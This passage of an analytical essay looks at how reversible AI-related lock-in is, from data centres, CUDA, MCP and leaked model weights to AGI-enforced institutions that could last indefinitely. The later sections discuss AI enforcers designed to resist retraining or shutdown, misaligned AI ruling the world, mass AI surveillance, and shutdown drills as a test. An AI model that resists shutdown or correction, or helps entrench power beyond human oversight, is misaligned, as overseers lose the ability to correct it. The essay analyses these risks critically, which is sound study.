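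| Part | Typical life or term | Other possible uses |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 5 to 6 years in company accounts | Other AI work and some scientific computing |
| Buildings | Several decades | Other kinds of computing |
| Grid connection | Several decades | Other large electricity users at the site |
| Long-term power contracts | Often 10 to 20 years | Resale of the electricity, if the contract allows it |

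Suppose a company spends $10 billion on chips that last 5 years and $4 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. If these assets lose value steadily, the company would write off up to $9.6 billion by closing the site after 2 years. After 5 years it would lose at most $3 billion by closing, and would need another $10 billion of chips to carry on. A data centre that replaced all its chips at once would therefore become cheap to close far more often than a coal plant does, but companies buy chips in batches, so some of them are nearly always new.

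Grid connections take longer to replace than chips. A large new site can wait several years for a connection where the grid is crowded, so owners have a strong reason to keep one even if their original plans fail. Several companies that mined Bitcoin have converted sites to AI. Core Scientific signed 12-year contracts in 2024 to host AI equipment for the cloud company CoreWeave. The specialised mining chips were useless for AI, but the power supply was valuable. A site can therefore outlast its original use, and a ban on one use might just lead the owner to switch to another.

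Contracts can also make leaving expensive. Under rules that Ohio regulators approved in 2025, new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The rules protect other customers from paying for unused power lines, but they also reduce what a company saves by closing early. They may also prevent some lock-in, because requests for new connections fell by more than half once companies had to commit money.

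A single AI data centre is easy to reuse for other computing, but if demand for AI collapsed, other computing probably couldn't fill all the data centres left empty. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, about 70% of it for AI. AI's share would be 120 to 153 gigawatts, at least twice what all data centres used in 2023.

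### Chip software and agent protocols

Nvidia launched CUDA, its software for programming its chips, in 2007. Code written directly in CUDA doesn't run on other companies' chips without translation, so developers who switch have to rewrite and test some of their work. Switching mostly takes engineers' time, though the code may also run slower on the new chips.

The largest AI developers can afford to use chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's. But switching can fail. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025 and had to go back to Nvidia's.

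Large companies have more to gain from switching chips because much of the switching cost is fixed. If rewriting the software costs $20 million and a rival's chips are 20% cheaper for the same work, switching saves money only for a company that would otherwise spend more than $100 million on chips. The success of a few large developers is therefore weak evidence about what share of users could leave. Widely used tools such as PyTorch hide many of the differences between chips, which should lower the threshold over time.

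Agent protocols have been easier to change so far. These are shared rules that let AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, connect to other software or to each other. OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 and closed them about a year later. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and within five months both OpenAI and Google had said they would support it. In 2025, IBM merged its months-old protocol for communication between agents into Google's rival protocol.

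These changes happened while few businesses depended on the protocols, so they are weak evidence about what will happen later. By the end of 2025 there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to particular tools or data. Developers can often write an adapter instead of replacing a server, which makes it easier to leave a protocol but can also keep an old one in use, as converters have done for IPv4. The best measures of lock-in here would be the share of tools an agent could still reach without MCP and the cost of adapters for the rest.

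### Copies that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't make other people delete their copies. Even if 1,000 people have copies and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting theirs, the chance that every copy disappears is about 0.004%.

AI model weights are hard to withdraw once people have downloaded them. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. In 2024, Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and other users soon posted copies.

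Governments and companies can still influence how people use these models. Websites can refuse to host them, cloud companies can refuse to run them, and laws can punish particular uses. These restrictions matter most for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them at home. Developers can also keep their later models private. Most users will move to better models eventually, but an old model that can help with a dangerous task doesn't lose that ability when a newer one comes out. The share of people still using a model is therefore a poor measure of how much risk remains from its release.

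Hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, are at the other extreme, because the developer can withdraw one from everybody at once. The effect on users depends on how much notice they get compared with the time they need to switch. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. With only 60 days' notice, a hospital that needs 90 days to test a replacement would have to go without a model for a month or use one it hasn't finished testing.

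Users can sometimes stop a company from withdrawing an AI model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people objected, including some who thought of the model as a companion, that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. In January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did so on 13 February despite further protests.

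The 0.1% figure understates how attached people were to GPT-4o, because users on the free plan could no longer choose it. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. But these users could not run the model themselves, so their resistance delayed its removal by only six months.

A company can retire a hosted model without destroying it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring back a retired model, but users couldn't do so without its agreement.

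## Whether institutions enforced by AI could be undone

A company that keeps an AI model's weights can restart exactly the same model decades later, whereas judges who disagree about the US Constitution can't ask James Madison how he would apply it to a new case. In the Forethought paper *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that stored AI systems could interpret and enforce an institution's rules for millions of years.

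They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that such institutions would be feasible and mostly leave aside how likely people are to build them.

### How AI could keep an institution going

Written rules record only a little of what their authors wanted. For example, the Bible's authors didn't write down enough of their views for us to tell what they would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. An AI that had discussed an institution's purpose at length with its founders could judge cases they never imagined. The purpose could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning a weapon or honouring a religion.

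Extra copies protect the stored AI from accidental damage. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong digit about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. Voting is this reliable only if errors in different copies are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies around the world.

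Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI's values from changing as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks against this drift:

- For important decisions, the institution restarts the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and asks for its judgement.
- It gives several copies the same facts in different orders, to see whether they reach the same answer.
- It often resets working systems to a version that has passed thorough tests.
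- Systems that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.

If the copies disagree, the institution could choose a safe option and keep its AIs away from whatever information caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology. But voting among copies protects less well against drift than against damaged data, because identical AIs might all accept the same misleading argument.

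The final step assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. AI would do all its essential work, so people couldn't bring it down by striking or refusing orders. AI could also watch for plots. In 2022, about $10 an hour rented roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, assigning one AI to watch each person on Earth would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would fall to about $20 trillion after twenty years and $3 trillion after thirty. Finnveden and colleagues expect that much less surveillance would be enough.

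They consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid, but are less sure about drift and alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stopping all change.

### What counts as lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues instead define a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome, which had been notably uncertain, becomes much less uncertain.

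Suppose a ruler with a loyal AI army could change any law but will never want to. Under Ord's definition, the laws are locked in only if we ignore the ruler's ability to change them. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, they are locked in because a well-informed observer could predict that they will stay. Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's definition because it is hard to say what an AI "can" do if its makers designed it to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition treats a rash decision the same as a careful one if nobody is likely to revisit either.

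Ord's definition is closer to entrenchment, while theirs is closer to durability that an observer could predict. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers a third idea: effects that last extremely long, change how good we should expect the future to be, and could easily not have happened. The last condition resembles counterfactual persistence. A ban on murder that lasted a million years wouldn't meet it if almost any civilisation would have had one anyway.

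### Whether AI would remove the old causes of collapse

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons why governments have been unstable and argue that each could matter less in future. Historical evidence suggests that the four differ greatly in importance, and AI wouldn't affect them all equally.

**Foreign intervention.** AI wouldn't by itself stop foreign countries from undoing an institution. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreign countries can also destabilise a government without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, after which its government rearmed. In the regime data, defeat in war ended many regimes in a few short periods and few at other times, so a long peace is weak evidence that the danger is low. Removing the danger would take a world government, one overwhelmingly dominant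 power, or weapons that made defence much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might favour defenders permanently, but he acknowledges that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

**Ageing and death.** The economist Bryan Caplan told 80,000 Hours, a podcast, that if Stalin had stopped ageing, there is an 80% chance he would still rule Russia. That implies a risk of losing power of only about 0.3% a year over another 65 to 70 years. Even among monarchies, the most durable autocracies, about 2% have ended each year since the Second World War. At that rate, Stalin would have had about a 25% chance of still being in power.

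Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found that most regimes also survive a dictator's death in office. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary of their study, reports that 87% of regimes were intact a year after such a death, compared with 43% after dictators left power in other ways. Ending ageing alone would therefore probably change less than people often suppose, which fits Sandberg's estimate of about four extra years for the average dictator.

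However, a regime can survive its leader's death and still change its policies. Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. The study of dictators' deaths doesn't test this claim, because it measures whether regimes survived, not whether their policies changed. Removing death could therefore preserve a ruler's policies even if it hardly changed how long regimes last.

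Mortality would also matter more if AI had already reduced the other dangers to a dictator's rule. Suppose a dictator has a 2% yearly risk of dying, and AI has cut his risk of losing power in other ways to 0.5%. Removing the risk of death would then extend his average rule from 40 years to 200. Rivals might attempt more coups if they could no longer wait for an old leader to die, which could offset some of this increase. *Alternation through Death* notes that violent opposition in the Soviet Union declined under Stalin's older successors, though this evidence is only anecdotal.

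Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, even without a cure for ageing, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine could explain this, but so could dictators becoming better at holding on to power.

New technology can destabilise institutions. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology's contribution to the fall of governments is hard to measure because datasets record the coup or uprising, not any invention that contributed to it. AI would probably speed up technological change before ending it. This source of instability disappears only when nothing important is left to invent, or when one group is so dominant that no invention could help its opponents catch up.

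Of the ways an institution could be undone, AI would probably affect internal rebellion the most. Coups of all kinds have ended more regimes than anything else, and a coup needs soldiers or officials who will join it or stand aside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rulers could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from human ones. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a person might fight each other, since each would want its own happiness. They expect purpose-built AI to be easier to control than such copies.

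Their list, which they don't claim is complete, leaves out the many regimes that ended because the rulers themselves chose to change them. A loyal AI army would help a ruler carry out such changes rather than prevent them.

### Constitutions and treaties enforced by AI

An AGI-enforced institution could bind its rulers too. In MacAskill's example, a dominant country, company or alliance wants to make a constitution permanent, and does so in four steps:

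1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for instance by building all military and police AIs to obey it and to stop anyone from building AIs that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places.
4. It regularly restarts the original AGI to check that the working systems still have the same goals.

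If AI police and soldiers enforced the constitution, a president who wanted an illegal third term could not get them to help or replace them with others who would. This protects the constitution only if the president can't retrain the AIs or switch them off. If he can, he is the only person who could still overturn it.

A country could use AI to enforce its institutions without dominating the world, but a stronger rival might still conquer it. MacAskill therefore also considers treaties. Two countries could agree that all their military and police AIs will enforce a treaty, provided each can inspect the other's systems and confirm what they will do. Nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its weights reliably enough for this.

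Governments might want such treaties because they often can't trust each other's promises. Two governments might both prefer peace to an arms race, for example, but each fear that the other will cheat. An enforced treaty could solve this problem, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that it could remain in force even if both sides came to regret it. Members of an ordinary treaty, by contrast, can always agree to end it.

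Binding agreements could also make threats more credible. Another essay from Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could enable "iron-clad contracts" between groups with different values, but that one group might also commit itself to doing something terrible unless another meets its demands. According to the essay, it is not obvious that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

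### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that a world government might first make itself very likely to stay in power for 10 years. During that time, it could find ways to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

MacAskill gives no figure for "very likely", so suppose the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period. After $n$ periods,

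$$\text{years survived} = 10\,(2^n - 1), \qquad \text{chance of surviving} = 0.9^n$$

After ten periods, it has a 35% chance of having lasted 10,230 years. This depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance of lasting 10,230 years |
|---|---|
| Periods double in length, 90% chance each | 35% |
| Periods double, 99% chance each | 90% |
| Periods double, 80% chance each | 11% |
| Periods grow by half each time, 90% chance each | About 20% |
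| Periods stay at 10 years, 90% chance each | Practically zero |
| Periods double, 90% each, plus a separate risk of 0.01% a year | 13% |
| Periods double, 90% each, plus a separate risk of 0.1% a year | About 0.001% |

The result depends mostly on each period being twice as long as the last. A 90% chance of surviving 10 years means a yearly risk of about 1%, but the same chance of surviving the tenth period, which lasts 5,120 years, means a yearly risk of about 0.002%. The example therefore assumes, without explanation, that the government makes itself about 500 times safer.

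The last two rows add a risk that the government can't reduce by securing its own power. The risk from natural disasters is small. Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century that they permanently end human civilisation, which would lower the 35% by less than half a percentage point. A rival power or a mistake in the AI's design is more worrying. The periods also may not be independent. If there is a 20% chance that the AI has a hidden flaw that eventually brings the government down, the 35% falls to 28%, however well each period seems to go.

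Even if each period is twice as long as the last, a 90% chance of surviving each one doesn't make the government permanent. Its chance of survival falls to 12% after twenty periods, or about 10.5 million years, and keeps falling towards zero. To have a chance of lasting forever, the government must also reduce its chance of failure in each successive period. If that chance is 10% in the first period and halves in each one after that, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

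MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal values, the American founders may have achieved escape velocity without knowing it. This is possible, but only two of the 37 constitutions that countries had written by 1814 survive, including the US Constitution, so anyone who expected in 1814 that all 37 would keep getting more secure would have been wrong about 35 of them.

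### Whether the enforcers would stay loyal

Using AI to enforce institutions depends on someone being able to align AGI reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment, because a dominant institution could use AI of roughly human ability, spend years studying each system, and ban anything more capable. But before it becomes dominant, the institution can't take that much time, because it has to compete with rivals who may be less careful. The AI that wins that competition may not be one the institution would have chosen to trust.

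If alignment failed, the planned institution would fail too, but the future wouldn't necessarily be easier to change. Finnveden and colleagues think the most likely result is that misaligned AI systems would rule the world. People might then have even less chance of undoing the outcome.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values. He adds that software doesn't die either, yet it changes and "consistently rots".

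Resetting an AI to its original version partly answers this objection, because the restored copy won't have changed. But software becomes less useful as the world around it changes, so an institution may have to update its AI to avoid falling behind, which risks drift. It can safely refuse to update only if no rival can take advantage. The argument about drift therefore depends on the argument about dominance.

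### Whether anyone could or would stop all change

Hanson can also easily imagine immortal beings that keep competing with each other, as bacteria do. He thinks a permanent takeover would require one AI to get far ahead of everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's 2025 paper argues that if AI progress keeps accelerating, a small lead could soon become decisive. History can't settle the question, because no country has ever had such a lead over the whole world. If several powers keep up with each other, the institutions of each will still face competition.

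People who could lock in their values might choose not to. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders can't change later. Most written constitutions include amendment procedures, which suggests founders usually want to allow some change. MacAskill replies that rulers have often tried to hold on to power, and that any group with strong values has a reason to protect them from its opponents.

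These positions are compatible, because rulers can keep their own options open while closing everyone else's. They can also decide gradually. A government might build surveillance and AI policing to get through a dangerous decade, then find that extending its power takes little extra. An institution could also block every change except one made by democratic vote, which would make it almost impossible to overthrow but still possible to reform.

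Attempts to prevent bad lock-in could also cause lock-in. In his 2022 book, MacAskill supported institutions that would limit competition between values and give humanity time to reflect. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to do this could freeze values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also notes that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time because it would face no competition from other states.

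### The unstable years before enforcement

AI could make institutions less stable before it makes any of them permanent. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that governments can sustain contradictory policies partly because they act slowly and leave some matters vague. AGI could remove this slack by speeding up decisions and extending their reach, pushing such governments towards failure. The paper doesn't estimate how many would fail, and it acknowledges that more powerful technology isn't necessarily destabilising.

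Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to accelerate the social and technological changes that lead to wars and shifts of power. If everything happened ten times faster, a regime with a 5% yearly risk of ending would have a 40% chance of ending within a year. They use this higher risk to explain why rulers would invest in stability, but it is also a reason to doubt that those rulers would survive long enough to benefit. In the escape velocity example, the first 10 years might be much harder to survive than later periods.

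Opponents may also react to the prospect of lock-in. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI without much resistance. He argues that movements and counter-movements could slow, redirect or reverse the process, and that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. He isn't responding to the lock-in papers, and he uses history to illustrate his argument rather than to measure reversibility. His argument applies best to the period before AI controls the police and army, when opponents can still win and could act sooner for fear of losing that chance.

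Some hopeful forecasts pass quickly over this period. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) reads a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as first calling democracy fragile and then looking forward to an "eternal 1991", in which AGI gives democracy a permanent advantage. The critics object that, in the essay, technology seems to turn something fragile into something permanent. This objection applies less to Finnveden and colleagues, who explain how permanence might work, though mostly for an institution that has already won.

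### When past hazard rates stop being a guide

An institution's hazard rate combines many risks, and AI could remove some without affecting others. Suppose a regime has a 6% risk of ending each year. Of this, 3 percentage points come from coups and uprisings, 1 from foreign powers, 1 from technological and social upheaval, and 1 from its rulers' own decisions.

| Risks that AI removes | Remaining yearly risk | Half-life |
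|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 12 years |
| Coups and uprisings | 3% | 23 years |
| All but the rulers' own decisions | 1% | 69 years |

For a regime to have a half-life of 1,000 years, its total annual risk of ending would have to fall below 0.07%. Removing the largest risk isn't enough, because even one small remaining risk will eventually end the regime. Historical rates are still useful for estimating the risks that remain. The record of coups is of little use for a country whose soldiers are all machines, but the record of wars still matters if that country has strong rivals.

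New data couldn't quickly replace the old rates. To be 95% confident that a yearly hazard is below 0.01%, researchers would need to observe about 30,000 years of institutional life without a failure. The main study of constitutions covers fewer than 13,000 country-years over more than two centuries. An AGI-enforced constitution that worked perfectly for 50 years would therefore provide almost no direct evidence that it could last for 10,000. Confidence would have to come from understanding how the constitution works and testing how it responds to attacks.

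Several changes would suggest that historical rates were becoming less relevant:

- Governments give AI the jobs of soldiers, police and officials who could otherwise refuse an order.
- Fewer people can retrain or shut down the AIs that enforce the rules, or their attempts to do so fail.
- Rival countries can verify each other's military AI and begin to rely on it to enforce treaties.
- One country or alliance becomes so far ahead that no rival could defeat it, or defence becomes much easier than attack.

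Researchers could also test whether an AI's preferences are becoming harder to change. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes several signs of this. One is that a model's answers stay the same when users rephrase their requests or mildly try to get around its rules. Another is that developers can reverse its core refusals only by changing many of its parameters or making it less capable. These are signs that a model is entrenched, not that an institution is, because whoever controls the computers can still switch the model off.

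The most direct test would be a shutdown drill, in which courts or legislators order the enforcing AI to stop and people check whether they can run the police, the army and the courts without it. The drill would have to include orders that the AI must resist under its rules, because an AI that allows routine maintenance might still block an attempt to replace it.
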